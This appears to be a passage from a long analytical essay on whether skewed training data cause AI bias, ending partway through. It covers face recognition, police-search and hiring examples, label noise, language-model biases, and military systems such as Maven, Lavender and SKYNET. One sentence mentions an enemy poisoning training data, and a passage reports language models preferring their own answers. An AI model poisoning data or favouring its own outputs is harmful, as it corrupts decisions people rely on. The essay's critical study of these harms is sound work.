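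A 2011 study found that face-recognition programs from Western countries did better on Caucasian faces than on East Asian ones, while programs from East Asia did better on East Asian faces. The East Asian programs' results suggest that East Asian faces are not inherently harder for software to recognise.

Face recognition has since become far more accurate, but the gaps remain. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests how often programs submitted by companies mistake two different people for the same person, an error called a false positive. In NIST's March 2025 results, the most accurate program had a false positive rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Among the ten best programs, the average rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times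 as high for women as for men. The Federation of American Scientists says that more recent data on somewhat different tasks show similar levels of bias.

The most extreme of these ratios are the least certain, because NIST has fewer photographs of narrowly defined groups, and because pictures from different countries may differ in their cameras, lighting and how often they are labeled with the wrong name. The chief scientist of one leading company said its own figures show a gap of a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups. Some companies, but not all, have narrowed their gaps within two or three years of their first test. In the related task of estimating people's ages, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that demographic disparities are falling among the newest programs in NIST's May 2026 results.

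Not all of these gaps come from training data. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positive rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, and that too few examples of a group in the training data can cause this. False negatives, or failures to match two pictures of the same person, depend heavily on photo quality. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera not adjusted for very tall or short people will capture their faces at an angle. These faults are in the operational data, so a more balanced training set would not correct them.

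Outsiders can't say how much of today's gap each cause explains, because companies keep their training data secret. The audits show that commercial programs are biased, but the evidence that data can cause such bias comes mainly from the experiments and from what happened when companies changed their data.

### When biased searches make a model favour the people searched

A model can also learn the opposite of the prejudice that shaped its data. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth show how this could happen with police searches. In their example, officers see things that are never recorded, such as how nervous someone looks, and search anyone who seems likely enough to be carrying contraband. Officers who are biased against one group search its members on weaker suspicion.

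Suppose that groups A and B each contain 100 people with identical files. In each group, 20 people look nervous, and half of them carry contraband. The other 80 look calm, and 5% of them carry it, so 14% of each group carries contraband. Officers are biased against group A and search anyone in it who has at least a 5% chance of carrying contraband. They therefore search all 100 people and find it on 14. In group B, they search only people with at least a 20% chance, so they search the 20 nervous people and find it on 10.

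A model that learns from the results of these searches will predict a risk of 50% for people in B and 14% for people in A. If the police then search anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, they will search everyone in B and nobody in A. If the officers had been unbiased, the model would have predicted 50% for both groups. The officers' bias against A has made the model treat A more leniently, an effect that Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal.

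The general rule behind the example is that officers search a person if

P ≥ c − τR

P is the chance that the person has contraband, given everything the officer can see, and c is the normal threshold for a search. R is 1 for members of the group that the officers are biased against and 0 for everyone else, and τ measures how biased the officers are. When τ increases, the officers start to search people whose P was too low before. Among people with the same file, these new searches succeed less often than the old ones, so the success rate in the records, which is what the model learns, falls or stays the same.

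The result changes if the model learns a different label from the same searches.

| What the model learns to predict | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds contraband, using only people who were searched | 14% | 50% |
| Whether an officer decides to search | 100% | 20% |
| Whether an officer searches and finds contraband, counting everyone else as innocent | 14% | 10% |

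A model that predicts the officer's decision copies the officer's bias, because the decision itself is biased. The last row also makes A look riskier than B, because the officers missed the four people in B who looked calm and had contraband, and those four appear in the data as innocent. In the top row, the bias affects only which people enter the data, while in the other two rows it affects the labels.

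For the bias to reverse, the officers must know something relevant that the file leaves out. If the file recorded nervousness, the model would learn separate risks for nervous and calm people, and searching more calm people would not lower the estimate for nervous ones. The search results must also be accurate, because planted or ignored evidence would put the bias back into the label. The officers must also judge people reasonably well, apart from their lower threshold for one group. Rambachan and Roth prove that the result holds despite some random error in the officers' judgment, but note that stereotypes or less precise judgments of one group could lead to other conclusions.

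They also ran a simulation with records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which include more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They treated the officers' stated reasons for each stop as information a model would lack. To create different levels of bias, they dropped half of the searches and varied which ones they kept, so that African Americans made up between 80% and 95% of the people searched. As the bias increased, the model trained on the search results put fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the population, while models trained on the other two labels put more of them there.

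The simulation shows that the effect is large enough to appear in realistic data, but not that any police force's software has reversed its officers' bias. The original searches already contained any bias the New York officers had.

The same logic applies when discrimination produces fewer records instead of more. A manager who demands more from one group of applicants will hire only its most impressive members. A model trained on how employees later perform will overestimate that group and favour its applicants. But if the model learns from the manager's scores, as in the hiring example in *Recovering from Biased Data*, it can reject them. Conversely, if an employer lowers the bar to help a disadvantaged group, a model trained on the performance of the people hired may rate that group lower as a result.

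Bias reversal does not cure discrimination. In the search example, the model is right about A but greatly overestimates the risk in B, so the police would search 80 calm people there for no good reason. In the hiring example, the model's estimates for the disadvantaged group become less accurate as the manager becomes more biased, even though the errors are in the group's favour. The examples show that to predict whom a model will harm, one needs to know what the label records as well as whether people discriminated when they collected the data. Whether military data contain anything as reliable as the result of a search is a separate question.

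### Why random errors do less harm

Errors in the labels do not always bias a model either. Suppose that labellers mark trucks as military or civilian, and that they get a random 20% of the labels wrong, in both directions. If a truck with certain features has a true probability p of being military, the chance that its label says "military" is

0.2 + 0.6p

If labellers correctly mark 80% of military trucks as military but wrongly mark 20% of civilian trucks the same way, a truck with a 70% true probability of being military will get a military label 62% of the time. A truck with a 30% true probability will get one 38% of the time. Both stay on the same side of 50%, so a model that fits these labels and picks the more likely answer will make the same choices as one trained on perfect labels. It will also rank the trucks in the same order. This holds for any error rate below 50%, as long as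 the rate is the same for all trucks.

Random errors in opposite directions cancel out when the true probability is 50%, but one-sided errors do not. This is how the labellers in the earlier screening example could push the model's estimate above the 50% threshold for a person whose true probability is 45%.

Random errors still cause problems. They pull every estimate towards 50%, so a real difference of 20 percentage points between two kinds of truck looks like 12. Developers then need roughly three times as many examples to detect the difference with the same confidence. A large network can also memorise the wrong labels if training goes on for too long.

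Random errors are more dangerous when the target is rare and the system raises an alarm at a low probability. If labellers make random errors in 20% of cases, they will label a person with a 2% chance of being a fighter as a "fighter" about 21% of the time. A system that learns from these labels and flags everyone above 10% would flag this person. Random errors can also create a systematic difference between groups if the error rates differ. If labellers make errors in 5% of cases in one group and 20% in another, two groups with the same true rate of 2% will appear to have rates of about 7% and 21%.

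Randomness in people's decisions can help a model trained on those decisions to correct their bias. If a manager rejects every applicant without a degree, there is no record of how such applicants would have performed. If the manager sometimes accepts one, the records include that person's performance. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, a hiring study by Bo Cowgill, concludes that a model can remove the human bias in its training data only if the human decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise the model will preserve the bias or make it worse.

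Cowgill tested this in a field experiment with applicants for white-collar jobs. The candidates the model selected were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and receive an offer, and they were more productive once hired. The improvement came from candidates, many with unconventional backgrounds, whom the company had previously judged in a noisy and biased way. So the model chose better candidates even though it learned from a biased record, but only because the people who made the record had been inconsistent.

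### Are clean or balanced data enough?

Although biased data can be harmless, a model can still be biased after its developers have cleaned up the data. Deleting the column for race or sex does little when a name or an address still reveals it. *Bias In, Bias Out* points out that if the remaining details reveal race completely, deleting the race column changes none of the predictions, including those that already favour the disadvantaged group. If they reveal race only partly, the deletion can widen or narrow the gap between the groups.

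Language models can infer a person's social group from subtle cues. The commentary *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes an experiment in which models received texts with the same content in different dialects. When a text was in African American English instead of Standard American English, several widely used models were more likely to give the speaker a low-status job, convict them of a crime and choose a death sentence. The same models described African Americans positively when asked about them directly. The texts never mentioned race, so removing mentions of race from the input would have made no difference.

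Balancing the data has limits too. BUPT-Balancedface, a collection of photographs for training face recognition, has equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but later analysis found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the pictures. The Federation of American Scientists also describes experiments in which balanced data still gave unequal results for men and women or for different races, and some in which less balanced data gave fairer and better results. Differences in hairstyles, beards and the lighting that different skin tones need may partly explain these results.

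A dataset can also be balanced in one respect and skewed in another. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* describes an experiment on medical scans in which the researchers varied how much more common a disease was among men than women in the training data. In the most extreme version, only men had the disease. A network trained on such data can use signs of a patient's sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and could then miss the disease in women even if half the people in the data were women.

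Developers might instead choose the proportions they want a model to reproduce. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) considers an image generator that should show women in each profession in the proportions recorded in official US statistics. Training the model on pictures with those proportions does not achieve this, and no current training method does. One reason is that a model amplifies imbalances when it favours the most common answer.

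Choices made after the data are fixed can also change the bias. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, cited by Biderman and colleagues, found that how much a model amplifies bias varies with its capacity and overconfidence. Two teams could therefore train models of different sizes on the same pictures and get different amounts of bias.

The threshold for raising an alarm is another such choice. The American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face-recognition program, which wrongly matched 28 of them, disproportionately people of colour, to police mugshots. Amazon replied that the testers had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, whereas it recommended 99% for police work. It also suggested that the collection of mugshots might have been skewed. A stricter threshold would have reduced false positives without any change to the training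 data, but it would also have increased false negatives.

Compression could also add bias. Engineers often shrink a finished network by removing some of its numbers or storing them less precisely, so that it can run on a phone or a small drone. If this raises a vehicle detector's error rate from 5% to 25% in a district that supplies only 5% of the test images, the overall error rises by one percentage point, which engineers may accept in exchange for a smaller network.

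### Biases that are hard to trace to the data

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that cleaner data, though valuable, are unlikely to be enough for language models, partly because these models often exaggerate the biases in their training data. They also cite biases that don't seem to come from the data. Language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people, and they rate their own answers above those of other models even when human judges consider them equally good. When selecting candidates, they can develop biases about invented social groups. These groups cannot have a reputation in the training data, and the researchers controlled how good the candidates were.

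Other experiments have found biases that appear only when a model is in use. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) let groups of language models interact until they settled on shared conventions. Strong collective biases could emerge even when the models showed none individually, so testing a single model would not have revealed them.

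Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found in *Mimicry Without Understanding* that language models can also draw a biased conclusion from information that contains no bias. They told two older models, GPT-4o and a version of Qwen, about two imaginary currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana. In one version, the models read that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. Anyone would choose the larger amount, so these preferences don't show which currency people like better. The models then chose between a safe payment in one currency and a lottery that paid out in either. They still tended to favour the currency that people had supposedly preferred.

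In a further test, the models read summaries of scientific papers about loss aversion, people's tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The stronger the loss aversion a paper reported, the more loss-averse the models' own choices were, even though the summaries accurately described loss aversion as a bias.

A reward model can strengthen a bias even if it is not biased that way itself. Hahm and colleagues repeated their experiment with four reward models from other developers, which all scored answers without the word "AI" higher when two answers were otherwise similar. These models still picked answers with the word more often as the number of options grew. The chatbot's better answers happened to contain the word, so clean comparison data would not have prevented this.

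Defenders of the "garbage in, garbage out" argument can reply that data still play a part in most of these cases. An address reveals someone's race only if the two are linked in the data. Compression is most likely to hurt groups with few examples. In the experiment with the four reward models, the researchers had trained the chatbot on examples in which the better answers contained "AI", so the bias came from an earlier set of training data. The invented currencies and the summaries of scientific papers were operational data. The models' tendency to follow what other people do may come from the human writing they trained on.

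The reply is also plausible for the biases that Marin-Llobet and colleagues consider new. They acknowledge that nearly all of the research they describe was done by people outside the AI companies, without access to the training data. Such researchers can say that a bias is unlikely to come from the data, but they can't check. AI-written text makes up a growing share of training data, which might explain some of the models' preference for it. In the case of the invented groups, a model that picks candidates and receives their results is collecting data as it goes. If the first member of a group does badly by chance, the model may avoid the group afterwards and never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

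There is also direct evidence for the reply. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports that models trained further on tweets by American partisans took on the biases in those tweets.

Everything a trained model does depends on its training data in some way, so showing that data contribute to a bias doesn't show that better data would remove it. If compressing a detector has made it worse in one district, using a larger network may be cheaper than collecting thousands of new pictures. If a camera underexposes dark skin, the solution is to improve the lighting.

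Developers also cannot yet predict from a data set how biased the resulting model will be. Biderman and colleagues contrast this with a model's overall loss, which developers can predict fairly well from the model's size and planned computing power. No comparable theory exists for bias, which each stage of training a language model might increase, preserve or reduce. There is therefore good reason to be more suspicious of a model trained on skewed data than of one trained on balanced data, but someone still has to measure the errors of both.

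## How is military data skewed?

Armed forces collect most of their data while fighting, or preparing to fight, particular enemies in particular places. The data are unlikely to represent every war those forces might enter, so the second premise of the "garbage in, garbage out" argument, that military data are skewed, is plausible. It is harder to say how badly the data are skewed, because outsiders rarely see them. According to Lawfare, Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Most of the evidence comes from what officials and programme staff have told reporters, and from similar civilian data.

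### Past theatres of war

Maven began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a book about the programme, told The Wire China that its staff initially focused on places such as Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan because American drones were already flying there. The military also had several years of older footage, but the team couldn't make it work with current systems. The training data therefore came from the wars and cameras of that time.

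Even a modest change of scenery caused problems for Maven's software. UAS Vision quotes General Jack Shanahan, who directed Maven, on an early deployment where the software still worked, but the area had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training video, as well as animals that had not appeared in it. Shanahan wanted to set aside the first five days of any deployment to refine the algorithm.

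Larger changes reduced accuracy more. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. People there walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, and Manson says that the objects were different too. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and could not tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. The models had not needed to make that distinction until commanders wanted to know which tanks were still worth hitting. An official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs much of Maven, said in C4ISRNET's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI* that the agency had not typically trained its models on destroyed equipment.

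Detection scores in Ukraine, which had dropped to between 10% and 30%, began to recover after the team collected pictures of Russian tanks and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. This is good evidence that the training data were a large part of the problem. The percentages are less trustworthy because they come from interviews and nobody has published the tests behind them.

Routine deletion can also skew the data. When Maven's staff tried to build a submarine detector, they found that the hard drives on the Navy's submarine-hunting aircraft were wiped after every mission. They eventually obtained such data and added hundreds of thousands of inputs from ships, ports and buoys. Since 2023 the US has also gathered an enormous amount of imagery of Chinese vessels, but Manson reports that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. Some of the remaining problems come from the operational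 data. For example, on a vessel with a single camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt the tracking.

### The Air Force detector

In the most widely cited American example, a target-recognition program became much less accurate when the sensor and viewing angle changed. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer on the US Air Force staff, described the test of the experimental program in 2021. The program performed well at first, when its data came from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When it received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

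The 90% in the title was the program's confidence in its own answers, not its accuracy on the first sensor. Simpson gave no measured accuracy for that sensor, so the size of the drop in accuracy is unknown. The program Simpson described was badly calibrated on the new data. An operator who trusted its confidence would have expected one wrong answer in ten and got seven or eight. Hiding detections with a confidence below, say, 80% might not have helped much, because the wrong answers could pass that filter too.

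Simpson blamed the people who had "fed it the wrong training data". That may well be correct, but three things changed between the two sets of data: the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles. A missile has a different outline from above than from the side. A new sensor may have a different resolution, and several missiles close together may be hard to tell apart. Testing one change at a time could have shown which mattered, and therefore which pictures to collect. More pictures from the old sensor at the old angle would probably not have helped much.

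The case also shows why a military may struggle to correct this kind of skew. A company that builds driverless cars can send out more cars to film pedestrians and streetlights in the rain. A military may have plenty of overhead satellite or drone imagery but very little of anything else, because other views weren't useful on the battlefield.

### Hidden enemies, simulated pictures and tired labellers

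Enemies also hide their equipment, which keeps it out of the data. Pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians, and a launcher enters the collection only if someone has found it. Like the jailed defendants in the bail example, the best-hidden launchers are missing from the training data and from any test that uses the same collection. A detector can score well on launchers that analysts could already find and still miss the ones the military most wants help finding.

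Developers increasingly fill such gaps with synthetic training data, pictures or video generated from real ones. These can add a missing angle or a layer of snow, but their makers have to know what the missile looks like and think of the places where it might stand. If every real picture shows a launcher on a desert road and nobody thinks to generate one under trees, the synthetic pictures will have the same gap. An enemy could also skew the data by planting misleading examples, a tactic known as data poisoning.

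People must then label the pictures, and a single algorithm for Maven might need 10,000 accurately labelled ones. Manson says that the programme first used volunteers from the armed services, who were neither good enough nor consistent. Some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The programme then tried a series of companies, with varying success, and the geospatial agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

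Trained analysts make mistakes too. In tests summarised in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Labellers with more time may do better. One-sided mistakes are again more dangerous. If a conscientious analyst takes every long object on a man's shoulder for a rifle, the model can learn to do the same.

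### Regional gaps in satellite images

Civilian researchers have measured geographic skew more carefully than public information about Maven allows. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, includes a test in which a network sorts satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. The researchers trained the network on 76,863 images taken between 2002 and 2013, then tested it on places missing from the training images, using images from the same years and from 2016 to 2018.

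| Region | Accuracy on images from 2002–2013 | Accuracy on images from 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |

A shortage of training images can't fully explain Africa's result. Africa and Oceania both had far fewer images than the other regions, but on images from the training years, the network did better in Africa than in Europe. Oceania had the fewest images of all, yet the network's results there remained the best of any region in the later years. The researchers suggest that Africa's buildings may have changed more over the period, and that Oceania's may look more like those of regions with plenty of data. The African images also had an unusual mix of buildings, with fewer recreational facilities and more single homes.

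When the researchers replaced half of the training images with more recent ones, keeping the total the same, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%. Old data therefore caused much of the poor performance. Testing the original network only on images from its own period would not have revealed the problem, because Africa would have appeared to be one of the regions where it performed best.

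Newer methods have not closed the gap. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, trained a separate classifier on each year's images and gave more weight to the years whose images most resembled the new ones. This raised overall accuracy on the later images from 46.7% with ordinary training of the same type of network to 50.2%. In the worst region, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 31.5%, less than the variation between repeated runs of the ordinary method.

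Large models trained on huge general collections of satellite images may be less geographically biased than models built for a single task. *GeoBS* (2025) gave the large models much lower scores for geographic bias. But of two large models it compared, the one that was almost always more accurate also had much stronger geographic bias.

An experiment by Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrain Where?*, suggests that collecting more local images may not fix the skew. They trained copies of the same model, each on 700,000 unlabelled images from either a single continent or six continents in equal shares. They then froze each copy and trained only a small final layer on fewer than 5,000 labelled images for each task. On a worldwide test of land and building types, the model first trained on European images scored 33%, the one trained on the balanced collection 23% and the one trained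 on African images 15%. The European-trained model also scored highest in tests confined to other continents. Across ten collections, performance was strongly correlated with how varied the pixel values were within each image, and only weakly with how many continents or types of land the collection covered.

This result shows that where the pictures came from is a poor guide to how well a model will perform, but it concerns only the first, unlabelled stage of training. The labelled examples still came from the places where the researchers tested the model, so the experiment does not show that a detector can learn to recognise targets in Africa from labelled examples from Europe.

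None of these tests involved weapons, and their percentages don't apply to a missile detector. The tests more closely resemble another military task, recognising what a building is for. Blanchard and Bruun imagine decision-support software meant to identify protected buildings that has learned what a church looks like only from Western architecture.

### When nobody establishes who was hit

Whether a tank is a T-72 doesn't depend on who labels it, and a soldier can sometimes inspect the wreck to check. It is often much harder to establish whether a person was a fighter. After an air strike on territory that the attacker doesn't control, there may be no investigation on the ground, and the dead may have had no uniform or papers. What gets recorded is then someone's judgment, often the same judgment that led to the strike.

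SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that in wars against armed groups, a person's status as a lawful target depends mainly on behaviour and function. Even a clear photograph may therefore not show whether someone is a lawful target. Some buildings, too, are military only because of how people are using them, such as a house that serves as a temporary command centre, whereas a weapons store is military by nature. Some experts whom SIPRI consulted stressed that the more a judgment depends on human behaviour, the more vulnerable it is to bias.

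When it isn't known whether a man was a fighter, one rule of thumb is to count him as one if he was of fighting age. Blanchard and Bruun cite research on the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets, as an example of targeting bias that has nothing to do with AI. If the people who record the results of strikes make the same assumption, they will label these men as fighters in the data.

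Suppose districts A and B each have 1,000 men, and analysts suspect the men in A more readily. They approve strikes that kill 100 men in A and 50 in B. In each district, 40 of the dead were fighters. If investigators established which of the dead were fighters, the records would show that 40% of the men killed in A were fighters, compared with 80% in B. A model trained on those records would learn that the analysts' suspicions were less reliable in A.

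If the military instead counts every man it killed as a fighter, the records will show 100 fighters in A and 50 in B. A will then seem to have twice as many fighters per head, and the analysts will seem never to have made a mistake. A model trained on these records will rate men in A as more likely to be fighters, and its ratings will look correct when tested against the same records.

In the police example, the bias could reverse because each search gave an independent result. Records of strikes often lack such a result. Captured fighters, recovered documents and later investigations sometimes provide one, but the strikes they cover are unlikely to be a random sample. Without independent results, the labels mostly record whom the military suspected, and the bias has no obvious way to reverse.

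### Civilians taken for threats, and civilians not seen

SIPRI describes two ways bias could harm civilians. Software may mistake them for lawful targets, or it may fail to detect them. SIPRI uses "bias" to mean unfair treatment. Its examples are hypothetical, and many came from a February 2025 workshop where 15 experts discussed imagined systems. The examples illustrate how a skew could kill people, but they aren't evidence of how often this happens.

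Bias can enter military data through a proxy, a trait treated as a sign that someone is hostile. Assuming that prepaid phone cards indicate an enemy fighter would wrongly implicate migrant workers. Assuming that groups of young men with guns are hostile would also cover hunters and wedding guests who fire into the air. A system trained on too few examples of people with sensory or intellectual impairments might treat shouting, or a failure to respond, as a hostile act.

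Surrender is especially hard to train for because it is rare, so there are few examples to learn from. Workshop participants considered a loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area before attacking, which would hold its fire if it detected arms raised above the head. Several pointed out that people in different cultures may surrender with different gestures. Such a weapon could attack someone who was surrendering in a way its developers had not thought of.

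Software that estimates how many civilians are near a target might miss people in wheelchairs because its training images contained none. The commander would then underestimate the harm from the strike. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict, so a data set that was representative before a war may not remain so.

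Phone data can also leave out civilians. If software treats phone activity as a sign that civilians are present, it may miss a family without phones. Adding more phone records would not fix this, because the family would still not be in them.

Bruun and Bo call for representative data but acknowledge that data specific to a place require more information about its inhabitants, which may mean more surveillance and less privacy. Collecting more data on a community that the military already watches too closely could also worsen the original skew.

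### How rare fighters multiply the errors

The number of civilians mistaken for fighters depends on how rare fighters are, as well as on how good the software is. Suppose a program screens 100,000 adults, of whom 1,000 are fighters. It detects 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians. It will flag 900 fighters and 4,950 civilians, so only about 15% of the people it flags are fighters.

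Suppose 20,000 of these adults belong to a minority with the same proportion of fighters, but the program wrongly flags 10% of the minority's civilians because the training data described them badly. If it wrongly flags 5% of civilians overall, it must wrongly flag 3.75% of the others.

| | Adults | Fighters | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
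| Minority | 20,000 | 200 | 180 | 1,980 | 8% |
| Everyone else | 80,000 | 800 | 720 | 2,970 | 20% |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |

The minority makes up a fifth of the population but 40% of the civilians wrongly flagged. Overall accuracy does not show this disparity. The program classifies about 95% of people correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 99% correctly.

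The choice of test data can hide the problem too. Fighters are rare in the population, but developers may collect as many examples of fighters as of civilians so that the model has enough to learn from. In a test on 500 fighters and 500 civilians, the same program would flag 450 fighters and 25 civilians, so about 95% of its flags would be right. Its error rates are the same as before, and the result differs only because fighters make up a larger share of the people tested.

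Correcting the skew against the minority would only partly solve the problem. If the program wrongly flagged 3.75% of civilians in every group, more than 1,200 people in the minority would avoid being flagged, but four out of five flags would still be wrong. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. Better data might achieve some of that reduction, and so might a second, independent source of evidence on each person flagged.

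These figures are invented, but real systems do produce large numbers of false alarms. According to *Point, click, destroy*, long after Maven reached Ukraine it was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would give analysts 1,000 false detections to weed out. The review does not give the number of real targets Maven found in the same area, so the share of detections that were false can't be calculated from it.

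## What do known cases of military targeting show?

Skewed training data can kill someone only if it makes the model wrong about a particular person or place, people act on the mistake, and the checks in between fail to catch it. Outsiders can rarely see all of these steps. For Israel's Lavender system, there is testimony about a flaw in the training data but no way to trace a particular death to it. More is known about how American missiles came to hit the school in Minab, Iran, but the reported fault there was an old database entry.

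### Lavender and the definition of "operative"

The most direct allegation that bad labels endangered civilians concerns Lavender, an AI system that Israeli intelligence reportedly used in Gaza after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation in +972 Magazine, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched the rest of the population for similar people. In the first weeks of the war, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

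One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and put civil defence workers in the training data, along with employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry. Civil defence workers are mostly rescuers and firefighters. The source thought learning from their communications made Lavender more likely to pick out civilians by mistake.

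This would be a one-sided labelling error, and adding more examples labelled under the same definition would not correct it. For example, a rescuer might phone the same few colleagues after every air strike and then hurry to the site. A model trained to treat that rescuer as an operative might also flag an ambulance driver who does the same.

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, the army checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. It found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and then gave sweeping approval for officers to use the lists. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. But the 90% depends on what the checkers counted as affiliation. If they also counted civil defence workers, they would have scored some of the mistakes caused by the loose label as correct.

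The army denied the account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. A plain database would have no training data to be biased. Abraham counters with a 2023 lecture in which an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a tool that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. The lecture makes the denial harder to accept, but it doesn't show which labels Lavender was trained on.

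The claim about the labels therefore rests mainly on one anonymous source. It is plausible because experiments elsewhere have shown that one-sided labels have this effect. But nobody has published a comparison with a version of Lavender trained on a stricter definition, so the number of people flagged because of the labels is unknown.

Other decisions put civilians in danger. Commanders changed the score at which someone counted as a target, and sources said a broader definition brought in more police and civil defence workers. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man. Some errors came from operational data, for example when a militant had given a phone to someone else. Sources also said the army was willing to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant, and that it often bombed such men at home. Many of those civilians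 would have died even if Lavender had identified every militant correctly.

The number of strikes mattered too. An article in Just Security reports that Israel attacked roughly 25,000 targets in just over two months, more than four times as many as in earlier wars in Gaza. The Israeli army argues that its AI systems make strikes more precise. Abraham, quoted in the Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*, says AI let Israel achieve "the effective results of carpet bombing" while appearing to be guided by data. This criticism would also apply to a well-trained system.

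### SKYNET and seven couriers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried something similar in Pakistan with far fewer examples. In 2015, The Intercept published NSA slides, leaked by Edward Snowden, about a program called SKYNET. The program searched the phone records of about 55 million people for al-Qaeda couriers. The records showed who called whom, when and from where, and SKYNET turned them into measures of how people travelled and used their phones.

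Grothoff and Porup (2016) analysed the slides for Ars Technica in *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*. The NSA had only seven known couriers to use as positive examples. It trained the program on six and tested whether the program could find the seventh among 100,000 randomly chosen phone users. Seven people can't show all the ways couriers behave, and these seven were couriers the agency had managed to identify. More cautious couriers may have had quite different habits.

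The slides report results at a setting where the program missed half of the couriers. One version wrongly flagged 0.18% of other people and a later version 0.008%. In a population of 55 million, those rates would mean about 99,000 and 4,400 people wrongly flagged. The share of missed couriers is very uncertain because, with only seven examples, one more miss raises it by 14 percentage points.

One of the program's top results was Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slides describe him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A reporter who interviews militants has to travel to where they are and phone people who know them, so a reporter's travel and calls can look a lot like a courier's. A program with so few couriers to learn from has little chance of telling the two apart.

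Whether SKYNET guided any strikes is disputed. Grothoff and Porup linked it to the thousands of people American drones had killed in Pakistan. They cited a former NSA director's remark, which was not about SKYNET, that the US kills people based on metadata (records about calls rather than their content). Robbins (2016) replied in the Guardian article *Has a rampaging AI algorithm really killed thousands in Pakistan?* that the slides contain no evidence of this link. A courier is also more useful alive, because following one may lead to a commander. The slides are good evidence that an intelligence agency tried to train a model on a tiny set of examples, but they don't show that anyone died because of it.

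### What Maven's accuracy figures leave out

Maven's detectors look for objects, so their answers are easier to check than a guess about whether someone is a militant. The best-known figures, cited earlier, are about 60% correct for Maven and 84% for human analysts. Air Force Times reports that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

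Maven's drop in performance in bad weather could have two causes. Its training data may have contained too few pictures of snow and fog, in which case adding more would help. Or the weather may have hidden the objects, so that even a well-trained model would struggle. Testing analysts on the same pictures would help to tell which, since people should also struggle if the pictures contain too little information. Camouflage causes similar trouble. A Ukrainian drone developer named Matviyuk told the paper that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

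An overall accuracy figure also combines false positives and false negatives, so it doesn't show how often Maven mistakes civilian objects for targets. The published figures are more than two years old and may not describe the models the US used against Iran in 2026.

### Somalia before and after Maven

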